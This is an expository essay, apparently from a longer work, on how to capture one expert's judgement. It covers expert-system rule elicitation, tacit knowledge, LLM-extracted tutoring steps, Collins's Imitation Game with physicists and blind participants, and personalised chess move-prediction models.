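Campbell built its system with Texas Instruments in the mid-1980s. The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems*, the text of an exhibition from that time, describes it as diagnosing malfunctions in the cookers that sterilise food in cans. One of its rules concerns a cooling spray at the wrong temperature. If the air signals into and out of the spray's controller are correct but the valve is not open, the valve is not working properly. The program works backwards from a possible fault, checking whether the facts that would establish it are true.

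Oravec instead writes in *Canning Knowledge* that the system's job was to gauge how long to cook the products, but the valve rule fits the museum's account better. Oravec also writes that Campbell reportedly meant the system to replace Cimino, although it could have been used to train apprentices.

Engineers obtained rules like this one by talking to experts. *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD* (Stefik and de Kleer, 1983) describes a common arrangement in which a specialist supplies sample problems and works with a computer scientist, known as a knowledge engineer. At the foundation, a knowledge engineer might show the reviewer an old application and ask why she rejected it. She says the budget was vague, and the engineer writes a rule that rejects applications with vague budgets. The engineer then finds an application with a vague budget that she funded. She explains that the applicant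 had finished two similar projects on time, so the engineer adds an exception to the rule. They continue until her decisions on new applications stop surprising them, or until they run out of time.

This procedure can uncover knowledge she would never have thought to mention, because each awkward case prompts her memory. But she has to give a reason for an exception before the engineer can add it to the rules. When she says an application "just felt wrong", the engineer has to leave the exception out or invent a reason, which may fit that application but fail on the next one.

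A rule about a stuck valve is also poor evidence of how a particular person judges. Anybody who understood the cooker could probably have written it, and whether the valve works is a matter of fact. Cimino's own judgement would have shown in how he diagnosed faults that competent colleagues diagnosed differently.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

By 1977 the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts was already a central concern of the field. That year the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum described the work of knowledge engineers in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, and later writers trace the idea of a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" to him. Engineers could reuse the part of an expert system that applied the rules, but they had to collect new rules from people for each new subject. The textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* uses "knowledge bottleneck" for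 all the difficulties that arise in this process, including the lack of a human expert to interview for some tasks.

After 15 person-years of work, INTERNIST-I's knowledge base covered roughly 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. For a patient with three major diagnoses, the chance that it covered all three was therefore only about 42%, which is why the team could use fewer than half of the cases it looked at.

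More interviewers could have fixed that shortage, but they would not have helped with knowledge that the expert cannot put into words. In *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, Stefik and Conway (1982) point out that the usual approach assumes the knowledge exists and engineers can find an expert who has it and can put it into words. They had learned from their work on chip design methods that these assumptions do not always hold. For a model of one person, the most doubtful assumption is that the person can put the knowledge into words.

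### What four teachers could state

Researchers use cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for observing and questioning experts, to try to recover the decisions behind the experts' actions. They expect experts who simply describe a job to leave some of those decisions out. The share left out is hard to measure because researchers count omissions against a fuller list of steps, which usually also comes from questioning experts. A step that no expert can state will be missing from both the description and the list, so researchers will not count it as an omission.

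In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked with four experienced teachers on how to respond when a child makes a mistake in mathematics. They showed two of the teachers real online sessions in which a novice tutor had replied to a mistake, and asked them to improve the reply. In weekly meetings they then asked what the teachers had noticed, how they had wanted to react and why.

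The answers led to a three-step procedure, with a menu of options at each step. The teacher first infers the type of error, such as a guess or a careless slip, then chooses a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the problem, and finally identifies the intention behind the strategy, such as diagnosing the mistake. The two original teachers then applied the procedure to new conversations, and the other two could also use it easily. This is fairly weak evidence that the procedure describes how they think, since people can follow a sensible checklist they have never used before.

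The Stanford team collected 700 conversations between novice tutors and children in the first to fifth grades, and had teachers record their decisions and write better replies. It then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to reply to the same kinds of mistake. Other teachers, who did not know where the replies came from, compared each one with the novice tutor's original on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4 scored 0.51 without the teachers' decisions, 0.83 with their decisions for that conversation, and 0.26 with random decisions. The teachers' own replies scored 1.02.

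GPT-4 did just as well, at 0.84, when it made its own decisions at the three steps. But the teachers had followed more varied paths through the three menus than the models did. So a model can make different decisions from the experts, with less variety, and still write replies that teachers rate as highly as those it writes from the experts' decisions.

### Decision steps inferred from transcripts

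If experts cannot state everything they know, a model might recover more of it from what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same tutoring data in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They showed GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, 320 conversations, each with the novice's reply and an expert's reply, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a list of steps. Makers of "coworker skills", files that instruct an AI agent to work like a particular colleague, do something similar with work records.

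One of the resulting lists has eight steps for the tutor: identify the mistake, acknowledge the student's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check for understanding and finish with praise.

Cho and colleagues compared this kind of guidance with four alternatives. The first was the procedure that the four teachers had stated. The second was a description of how expert teachers think, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations. The third was a list drawn from the conversations but restricted to exactly three steps, to match the teachers' procedure. The fourth was no guidance.

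In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 conversations that it had not seen when it wrote the steps. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each received one kind of guidance or none, looked at three worked examples, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first study also for how human it sounded.

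| Guidance | Model's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Steps the teachers had stated | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Steps from conversations, no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps from the conversations scored higher than the teachers' stated procedure, by about 0.25 points in the first study and 0.52 in the second. With these steps, the novices scored about the same as the experts. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell, since the model apparently found something in the teachers' replies that the teachers had not managed to include in their procedure.

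A more ordinary explanation is that the two documents differ in form as well as in origin. The teachers' procedure is a menu for classifying decisions, and it offers "encourage the student" as one strategy among many. The list from the conversations is a set of instructions, and its second step is to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, which a novice can do immediately. Among the novices, the list's advantage over the teachers' procedure was clear for caring, at 0.82 points, but not statistically significant for usefulness. The teachers surely knew that children like encouragement, but nobody had asked them to write instructions for beginners. The experiment therefore cannot separate what they were unable to say from what they had no reason to say in that format.

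### Was it copying the experts' style?

Cho and colleagues ran two main checks on whether the model had merely picked up the experts' manner. In the first, they varied how many conversations GPT-4o saw. Its scores were unstable and near or below the experts' level with one to three conversations, and settled above that level with many more. Cho and colleagues argue that this learning curve shows the model extracting patterns of decision, since mere imitation should not need so many examples. But learning a style can also take many examples. Three replies might all open with praise by chance, or none might, and only a larger sample would show how common such openings were.

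In the second check, Cho and colleagues replaced the steps with advice from elsewhere. Two sets of tips on teaching writing did worse than the steps from the conversations, even after the researchers swapped the writing terms for mathematical ones. General tips on correcting students, such as "show you care" and "give specific suggestions for improvement", did about as well overall as the steps. These tips came from a college's tutoring page and a university teaching centre's newsletter.

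These tips are a good generic baseline. The steps from the conversations produced more useful replies than either set, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, which suggests that GPT-4o had learned something about teaching mathematics to children. But the general tips did at least as well as the steps on caring. The steps' clearest advantage over the teachers' stated procedure was also in caring, so that part of the advantage can be explained without hidden expertise. When Cho and colleagues let GPT-4o search all 420 training conversations, its steps did beat the general tips overall, again because the replies were more useful.

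When the first study was repeated with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, steps inferred from the conversations again beat the teachers' stated procedure, but they were not significantly better than steps the same model wrote without access to the conversations. Those models may already have contained enough information about good tutoring that the experts' behaviour added little. The older, weaker Claude 3 Haiku gained nothing from the steps it inferred, and its replies scored better with the teachers' procedure.

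### A model marking its own advice

In the main analysis, GPT-4o wrote the steps and also judged the replies that followed them. Cho and colleagues checked its scores against those of eight people who had tutored mathematics, who rated 40 replies without knowing which condition each came from. GPT-4o's ranks and the tutors' correlated at 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and only 0.54 for usefulness.

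That is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o can tell good replies from bad ones, but much weaker evidence about small differences between conditions. If GPT-4o gave a quarter-point bonus to any reply that followed its own advice, the bonus would account for the whole advantage over the teachers' procedure in the first study. It would hardly change the correlation, because the 40 replies ranged from novices' attempts to experts' answers. Comparing average human ratings for each condition would test this directly, but Cho and colleagues report only the correlations.

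They also had Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, score the replies, and the main results held. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o was favouring its own prose. The two models could still share a bias that teachers don't have, and the earlier study gives some reason to suspect this. Its human judges rated the teachers' replies twice as high as unaided GPT-4's. In the newer study, GPT-4o rated the experts' replies only about 0.04 points above its own unaided ones, and 0.68 points below those it wrote with steps from the conversations. The studies used different models and scales, and Cho and colleagues had changed the definition of usefulness to favour replies that don't give away the answer, so the human and model judges may disagree less than these figures suggest.

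### Whose judgement was it?

Even with better judges, this would not test behavioural fidelity. GPT-4o rated the guided replies as better than the expert teachers' and less variable in quality, so they must have differed from what the teachers wrote, as Goldberg's equations had differed from the clinicians' judgements.

The steps do not describe any one teacher either. GPT-4o's records gave the lesson topic, the conversation and the two replies, but did not identify the expert who had written the better reply, so it could only blend the experts' methods. If one teacher liked to draw pictures and another preferred to ask questions, a list that recommended both would be good advice for a novice but would not reliably predict what either teacher would do next.

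The original data could support a stricter test, because Wang and colleagues collected two expert responses to every conversation, along with the decisions behind them. A researcher who knew which teacher wrote each response could give a model one teacher's earlier responses and have it predict which strategy that teacher would choose for new mistakes. The researcher could then run a swap test between the two teachers. The most informative conversations would be those where the two teachers chose different strategies, provided each would make the same choice again.

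## A sociologist answers as a physicist: the Imitation Game

Knowledge engineers questioned experts to write down their rules, whereas Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, talked to gravitational-wave physicists for decades to understand them. He first interviewed them in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He learned to discuss their physics over dinner, but he could not do a calculation or help build a detector. He then took part in a test of whether physicists could tell his answers from a fellow physicist's.

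In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes how a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions and emailed them to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins, and tried to identify his. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins as the real physicist. Jim Giles reported the result in *Nature* in July 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", but Collins insists that he was showing real understanding, not playing a hoax.

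Slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences reproduce some of the questions. One asks whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from all over the sky, and both respondents said yes. Another asks whether a laser interferometer, a detector with two long arms, could measure the effect of an imagined wave that makes a ring of particles grow and shrink without changing shape. One respondent said yes, provided the physicists analysed the sum of the changes in the two arms rather than the difference. The other said it depended on the direction of the source. The judges were unsure even though some of the answers differed.

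The organisers made the test easier for Collins in some ways. They banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked about personal matters such as who had supervised his doctorate. They also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style and had the judges concentrate on the technical content (Collins and Evans, 2015, *Expertise Revisited I*). The editing helped hide a sociologist's prose, but it also meant he could not pass by surface imitation alone.

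Nine judges are too few to show that physicists can't spot Collins. If each judge had a 28% chance of picking out the physicist, all nine would still fail about one time in 20. They also all read the same two sets of answers, so adding judges would not have shown whether Collins could do as well with other questions or against another physicist.

### Talking about the work and doing it

Collins calls what he had learned interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a practice. He lacked contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. Physicists in the field normally have both. Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans argue that peer review depends on interactional expertise, because reviewers often judge work they do not do themselves. The foundation's reviewer probably does the same with many of the applications she reads.

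This fluency involves much more than knowing the vocabulary. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO, about whether unknown sources of noise might spoil its four-kilometre detectors. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary noise level, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, though he considered such noise a technical nuisance and not a fundamental problem. When Collins wrote up the exchange, he stopped before his own question and challenged readers to work out what he should say next. He expected many readers to be able to follow the argument but not continue it.

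Collins and Evans also propose a "strong interactional hypothesis". It holds that, in principle, no test using language alone could distinguish someone who has fully learned a field's language from someone who also does the work. The idea grew out of a dispute about whether a computer would need a body to be intelligent. Collins accepted that a language of tennis could not exist unless some people played tennis, but he argued that an individual could learn it without playing.

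### People who pretend to be each other

The Imitation Game takes its name from a parlour game in which hidden men and women pretend to be each other while answering written questions. Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on the same game. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes the Cardiff version, in which three people sit apart and exchange text messages. The judge belongs to the group whose expertise the researchers are testing, and usually writes six to eight questions. Another member of the group answers naturally, while an outsider tries to answer as a member would. The judge compares the answers, decides who is pretending, and gives a reason and a level of confidence.

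The researchers run the game in both directions. In one, colour-blind people pretend to have normal colour vision, and judges who have it try to identify them. Collins and Evans call this the chance condition because they expect the judges to do no better than guessing. In the identify condition, people with normal colour vision pretend to be colour-blind, and colour-blind judges try to identify them. If judges were bad at the game in general, they would do badly in both conditions.

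The score is the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right identifications − wrong identifications) ÷ all judgements, including "don't know"

Guessing gives a ratio of about zero, and perfect judges would score one. If nobody answers "don't know", a ratio of 0.33 means that the judges were right about two-thirds of the time. The Cardiff slides give these results:

| Ability | Chance condition | Ratio | Identify condition | Ratio |
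|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour vision | Colour-blind people pretend to have it | 0.05 | People who have it pretend to be colour-blind | 0.33 |
| Perfect pitch | People who have it pretend to lack it | 0.00 | People who lack it pretend to have it | 0.73 |
| Sight | Blind people pretend to have it | 0.13 | Sighted people pretend to be blind | 0.86 |

Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, but most people with normal vision have heard little about being colour-blind. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) concluded in *Experiments with interactional expertise* that people well socialised in a group's language are indistinguishable in conversation from those who share its practice.

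The perfect-pitch result strengthens this explanation. Colour-blind people lack the ability in question and people with perfect pitch have it, yet both groups pretended successfully. Both are minorities who grew up surrounded by the majority's way of talking. The slides also show almost no asymmetry between men and women, with ratios of 0.10 and 0.16, as expected of two groups who talk to each other constantly.

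But the two conditions differ in their judges as well as their pretenders, and the judges write their own questions. The researchers Ribeiro and Lima object that some judges know much better than others what to ask. For instance, colour-blind people know that others wrongly think they read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so a colour-blind judge can ask about traffic lights and look for that mistake. People with normal vision may never have noticed anything about seeing colour that would make a good question.

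Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, agree that the judge affects the result. They reply that colour-blind judges learned what other people believe by talking to them, which is interactional expertise, and that a pretender still has to give plausible answers whatever the judge asks. This defends the concept well, but it doesn't show how much of a low ratio comes from skilful pretending and how much from weak questions.

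Arsal and colleagues reduced this problem by giving everyone the same task. Eight blind and eight sighted people described their thoughts when crossing a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Blind people, sighted people and sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around then judged the descriptions one at a time. The results again supported the idea that people acquire a group's tacit knowledge through immersion in it. Using the same task made the comparison fairer, but judges could no longer follow up a suspicious answer.

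### The physicist's test again, with comparison groups

In 2015, after several years of reduced contact with the field, Collins took a new physics test, with eight questions set by a Cardiff physics professor. Three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work also took it. Markers received all 72 answers in random order and gave each from one to four points, so each person could score at most 32.

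| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | From two social scientists new to the subject | From Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 | 11 |

This is better evidence than the first test because the questions could separate insiders from outsiders, including other physicists. The results also depended heavily on the judges, because the social scientists who were new to the subject gave everybody similar marks, much as strangers had trouble recognising the volunteer in Guo and colleagues' study of private messages.

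Collins's high mark for himself was partly a mistake. One question was about which kinds of noise physicists would reduce by putting a detector underground. He thought the main benefit was avoiding the changing gravitational pull of wind-blown air, and he marked the physicists down for disagreeing. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. A model built from the reviewer's old reports would miss such changes too, but she would have heard about them from colleagues.

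In both physics tests, Collins had to answer as a competent gravitational-wave physicist would. He could do that without giving the answer that any particular physicist would have given, so the tests did not measure how faithfully he could imitate one person. Testing that requires the person being imitated to be the other respondent, as in a later experiment that asked judges to pick out the philosopher Daniel Dennett's real answers from those of a language model.

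### Lasers that would not work from the instructions

Collins had studied physicists' unwritten knowledge before. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to build a TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a high-power gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Collins later added that nobody succeeded when their only informant was a middleman who had not built one. Interactional expertise would not have been enough to pass on this skill.

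In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins described one cause of failure. The laser had a large, heavy capacitor, which anyone working from the circuit diagram would put on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (opposition to a rapid change in current) was too high for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and copied it, whether or not they knew why it was there.

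Written information could also mislead. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. But a third laboratory had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had one that used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

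Some of this knowledge was unwritten because scientists kept it back. One told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins separates tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why nobody has stated it:

- **Relational tacit knowledge** is knowledge that people could state but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, assume that others know it or don't realise that it matters. The position of the capacitor is an example.
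- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is in the body, like Polanyi's ability to balance on a bicycle. A scientist might be able to write down the mechanics of balancing, but a learner could not ride by following them.
- **Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living or working among its members. Riding in traffic requires it, because cyclists have to understand what drivers and pedestrians expect of one another.

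A conversation in text can reveal relational tacit knowledge if the judge asks about it. Somebody who had only seen the circuit diagram probably could not explain why the capacitor had to be so close to the electrode. But the judge would have to know to ask, and in the early 1970s even people with working lasers did not fully understand why they worked.

Text can show whether somebody has learned how people with a somatic skill talk about it, but not whether they have the skill themselves. A person may describe perfectly well how to file an electrode and still ruin it.

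The Imitation Game is best at detecting collective tacit knowledge. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer who had lost credibility over his claims to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking the waves to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists in the field about it and found that he was the only one who had read it, because they had all decided they could ignore Weber. To an outsider the paper looked important, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of a large preprint server. By asking how seriously to take the paper, a judge could catch a pretender who had learned the field only from its publications. But insiders share this knowledge, so a model could have all of it and still disagree with the reviewer about an application on which her colleagues would also disagree.

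### Can the language come without the practice?

Ribeiro and Lima argue that deep understanding has to come from practice, or at least from being close to it, and they point out that Collins had visited the detectors. Collins and Evans reply that on these visits Collins saw concrete tunnels, steel tubes and screens he mostly could not interpret, and that the visits helped him mainly because he met people to talk to.

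Their best example concerns TAMA, a Japanese detector with unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed light scattered from the inside of a tube, but Collins's host there told him that knocking the tube made no difference to the output. Collins later used this to persuade LIGO's project manager, Gary Sanders, that scattered light was not the cause. Collins can't remember whether he knocked the tube himself. He and Evans argue that it doesn't matter, since Sanders changed his mind after only hearing about it.

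They regard the experiment with blind people as stronger evidence, because blind people can't have learned about sight by watching. They had expected it to show where their hypothesis failed. In one game, a sighted judge asked how accurately a human could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line. The blind respondent, who was pretending to be sighted, replied that players are rarely level with the line, and that a line judge could not detect a gap of one millimetre. Four other people later read the dialogue. Two suspected the blind respondent. A third thought he knew details that a blind person would not have heard on the radio. The fourth suspected the sighted respondent, who seemed to know little about the technology used for line calls.

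The participants had lost their sight in early childhood, so they may have had some visual experience to draw on, although the organisers told judges to ask only about adult life. Collins and Evans acknowledge that their hypothesis is hard to prove or disprove. A pass supports it only if the person learned entirely from language, and a failure counts against it only if the person had every opportunity to learn.

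The ban on mathematics is a more serious weakness in the physics test. Collins and Evans defend it by saying that physicists do not use mathematics when they talk in meetings or review papers, and that many hardly need it at all. In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, the reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also argued that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test. Collins's later test gives some reason to doubt this, since the other physicists scored well below him, but the markers were scoring short answers, and nobody asked him or the astronomers to find an error in a calculation.

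## Chess models trained on individual players

In Collins's tests, any answer a competent physicist might give could earn full marks. To measure behavioural fidelity, researchers need many decisions by one particular person, and online chess provides them. Lichess, a free chess website, publishes its users' games, which numbered more than a billion by 2020. Each position is a case, and the player's move is a recorded judgement. Most positions after the opening have never come up in the player's earlier games, so they make good held-out cases.

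Chess also has an independent measure of how good a move is. Chess programs, known as engines, have been stronger than any human since about 2005, and researchers use them to estimate how much each move lowers the player's chances of winning, so they can check whether a model predicts a player's bad moves as well as the good ones.

### Maia, a model of the typical player

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, began by testing how well ordinary engines predict human moves. Stockfish, one of the strongest, chose the same move as the human 33% to 41% of the time. Leela, which had learned by playing against itself, reached 46% at best. Weakening Stockfish to a human level did not help, because a weakened engine makes different mistakes from a weak player, even if it loses as often. Stockfish's strongest versions were the best at predicting players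 of almost every level, including weak ones.

They then trained a neural network called Maia to predict human moves. Given a position and the moves leading up to it, Maia assigns a probability to every possible move. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in a different narrow band of ratings, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the Lichess average was about 1525. The versions correctly predicted 46% to 53% of moves, and each did best on players rated close to those it was trained on. When the researchers let Maia search ahead, as engines do, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

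Maia knows a player's approximate strength and nothing else about them, so it is a demanding generic baseline for a model of one player.

### Training on one player's games

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, further trained the version of Maia for 1900-rated players on one player's games at a time. Their main group was 400 players who had each played at least 20,000 games, and they added smaller samples of less active players. They used 80% of each player's games for training and kept 10% for the final test, in which they ignored the first ten plies (five moves by each side). This table compares the personalised models with the version of Maia closest to each player's rating.

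| Games the player had played (minimum) | Median games used for training | Nearest Maia | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,176 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 2,432 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 5,081 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 7,587 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 10,292 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 13,116 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Personalisation improved the predictions by 5.2 points for the most active players but made them worse for the least active, probably because the model overfitted a small sample.

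How impressive that is depends on how predictable the players are. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that an amateur won't always play the same move in the same position, so even a perfect model would score far below 100%. They don't say how far. The models of the most active players would have closed 30% of the gap between Maia and a perfect model if the best achievable score were 70%, but only 14% if it were 90%.

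Memorised openings do not explain the gain. Players repeat their favourite openings, but by ply 20 fewer than 10% of the test positions had appeared in the player's training games, and by ply 30 almost none had. Yet the personalised models stayed clearly ahead of Maia throughout the game. They did just as well on held-out games from a later month.

### Running every model on every player

A personalised model might beat Maia by learning habits common to all very active players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues checked this with a swap test, running all 400 models on 100 games by each player, again without the first ten plies, and counting each model's correct predictions. The player's own model got the most right 94.5% of the time, compared with the 0.25% chance of picking that model at random.

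The individual differences behind this result were small. The researchers give representative accuracies of 55% for a player's own model and 50% for another player's. That difference is almost impossible to notice on one move, but a player makes about 4,000 moves in 100 games. The player's own model should predict about 2,200 of them correctly, and another player's model about 2,000. If the moves were independent, chance would typically shift each total by only about 32.

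The researchers also derived a number of moves that is guaranteed to be enough:

m > (24 ÷ ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of moves, n is the number of players, ε is the relative advantage of the right model, and δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong player. In this example ε is 0.1, because 55 is 10% more than 50. For 400 players and a 10% chance of error, the formula gives just under 20,000 moves, or about 500 games. This bound is cautious, and the real test succeeded with a fifth as many moves.

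A model can pass a swap test and still be a poor predictor. The other players' models did worse than Maia, the generic baseline, so they were easier to beat. A player's own model may also have done better partly because it was trained on the kinds of position that player usually reaches. Suppose Anna always starts by moving her queen's pawn and Ben by moving his king's pawn. Ben's model was trained on few positions like Anna's, so it may predict her moves badly even where Ben would have played the same move. A stricter swap test would use positions that both players had faced and handled differently.

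### Why it is easier to identify a player than to predict a move

In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a network that identifies players but cannot predict their moves. It converts each game into a list of 512 numbers and averages the lists across a player's games. Training brings the lists from one player's games close together and moves them away from other players' lists. To identify an unknown player, the network averages the lists from 100 of their games and picks the candidate whose average, taken from 100 other games, is nearest.

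With 2,844 candidates, the network identified the right player from whole games 98% of the time. But a simple method that used only five opening moves was right 93% of the time, so recognising a player's favourite openings could account for most of the network's accuracy. When the researchers removed everything before move 15, the simple method fell to 24% and the network only to 86%. The network was also right 93% of the time in a smaller pool of players all rated around 1900, so it was not just detecting skill.

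With the same early moves removed, the personalised versions of Maia identified 55% of the original 400 players, while the network identified 95%.

Identification is easier partly because it combines thousands of weak clues, while a move prediction has to be right about one position. A single unusual habit can also be enough to identify somebody, as with the doctors who recognised their own charts. To predict a player's moves, the model must know what they do in every kind of position, including ones where they have no unusual habits. Tang and colleagues add that an identifier only has to choose from a fixed list of people.

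The network can also use the positions themselves as evidence of who is playing, whereas a move predictor is given the position and has to predict the move. Even without the first 15 moves, the network placed players with the same favourite openings close together, presumably because an opening shapes the positions that follow. When the researchers split one player's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two halves were on average as far apart as two different players. So the network was partly recognising players by the openings they had prepared. Similarly, if somebody could identify the foundation's reviewer from a stack of her reports, it might be because she handles most of the chemistry applications.

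### A player's own mistakes

Good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, partly because many players would find them. A player's mistakes are therefore a better test of whether a model has learned anything specific to that player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the personalised models predicted moves of every quality better than Maia did, including serious blunders. They then identified players from blunders alone, meaning moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. They picked the right player 98.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% using all moves.

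They conclude that mistakes are the most distinctive moves, but the difference is two or three players out of 400, which is too small to show that. Still, blunders made up only about a third of the moves and identified players just as well as the full set did, so they must contain plenty of personal information. This comparison used whole games, so some of that information may come from dubious openings that a player keeps repeating.

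The models were still less accurate on blunders than on good moves. Some blunders are one-off slips, as many of the fingerprint examiners' mistakes were, and no model could predict such slips from the player's past games.

### Fewer games and stronger players

Those models needed a separate network and thousands of games for each player. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, instead trained one network for 47,864 players. The network has a set of adjustable components that all the players share, and a list of 256 numbers for each player sets how strongly each component acts. Personalisation raised the average accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%, although accuracy for individual players ranged from 45% to 69%. When the researchers fitted separate lists to different parts of one player's games, the lists resembled each other much more than they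 resembled other players' lists, which suggests that they describe something stable about the player.

Tang and colleagues reduced the number of games needed to about 20. They first trained a model on "prototype" players with long records. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes most like that player, and the model starts from a blend of them before learning from the player's own moves. With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 53.2%. With 500 games it reached 53.7%, so most of the gain came from the first 20 games. Some of the gain may not be specific to the player, because training on the prototypes also changed the model.

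Personalisation has added much less for the strongest players. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, modelled 16 of the best players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and gained half a point. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, started from Maia-3, the latest general model, and added an engine's evaluations of the likely moves. For players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 61.1% to 68.2%, and adding the player's identity raised it to 68.4%. Across all players rated above 2500, adding identity led the model to give their actual moves a slightly higher probability but left accuracy unchanged. This small benefit came mostly in the opening and disappeared when players had less than ten seconds left.

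| Study | Players | Without the player's identity | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omi and colleagues | 47,864 on Lichess | 54.4% | 59.0% |
| Tang and colleagues, 20 games each | 110 on Lichess | 51.5% | 53.2% |
| Sogliuzzo and colleagues | 16 world-class players | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Carlson | Players rated above 2500 | 62.8% | 62.8% |

The studies used different games and rules, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Still, general models have improved a great deal. On Carlson's games by players rated 1000 to 2500, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves without being given the player's identity. The personalised versions of the first Maia scored about the same on the games used to test them. A score that once required a player's whole history may now be very weak evidence that a model has captured that player.

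In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) ran a swap test on eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. With both methods tested, each player's own model predicted that player's moves best. But on average it gave those moves only about 0.4% more probability than the other players' models did with the first method, and 2% more with the second. More than half of the 2% margin arose because the other players' models did worse than a generic one. Hanna also withheld from training every game the eight had played against each other, then had their models play those matches. With the second method, the simulated games were closer to the real ones in their openings, but no closer in how often each player won.

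### Can a model be faithful if it gets most moves wrong?

Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that move accuracy is the wrong measure because it penalises natural variation. They propose comparing the overall pattern of a model's moves with the player's. Their method places each move on a two-dimensional map according to the board before and after it, divides the map into a grid and compares how often the model's and the player's moves fall in each cell. A score of zero means the patterns are identical. When they added search to their personalised models, move accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, but the score improved from 0.141 to 0.101.

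They are right about accuracy, but a model could match the overall pattern while choosing the wrong move in most positions, just as simulated surveys can match a population's overall answers without matching each person's. The researchers themselves warn that the search may only have smoothed the distribution. Carlson and Hanna score the probability that a model gave to the move played, which allows for variation and still tests each decision.

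### What the foundation could borrow

If the foundation's reviewer had judged 100 applications a year for thirty years, the foundation would have 3,000 of her verdicts, about as many decisions as a player makes in 75 games. That is far too few for the first personalised models but plenty for the method of Tang and colleagues, which needs little data because it starts from a model trained on millions of other people's games. The foundation has no comparable record of other reviewers judging similar applications.

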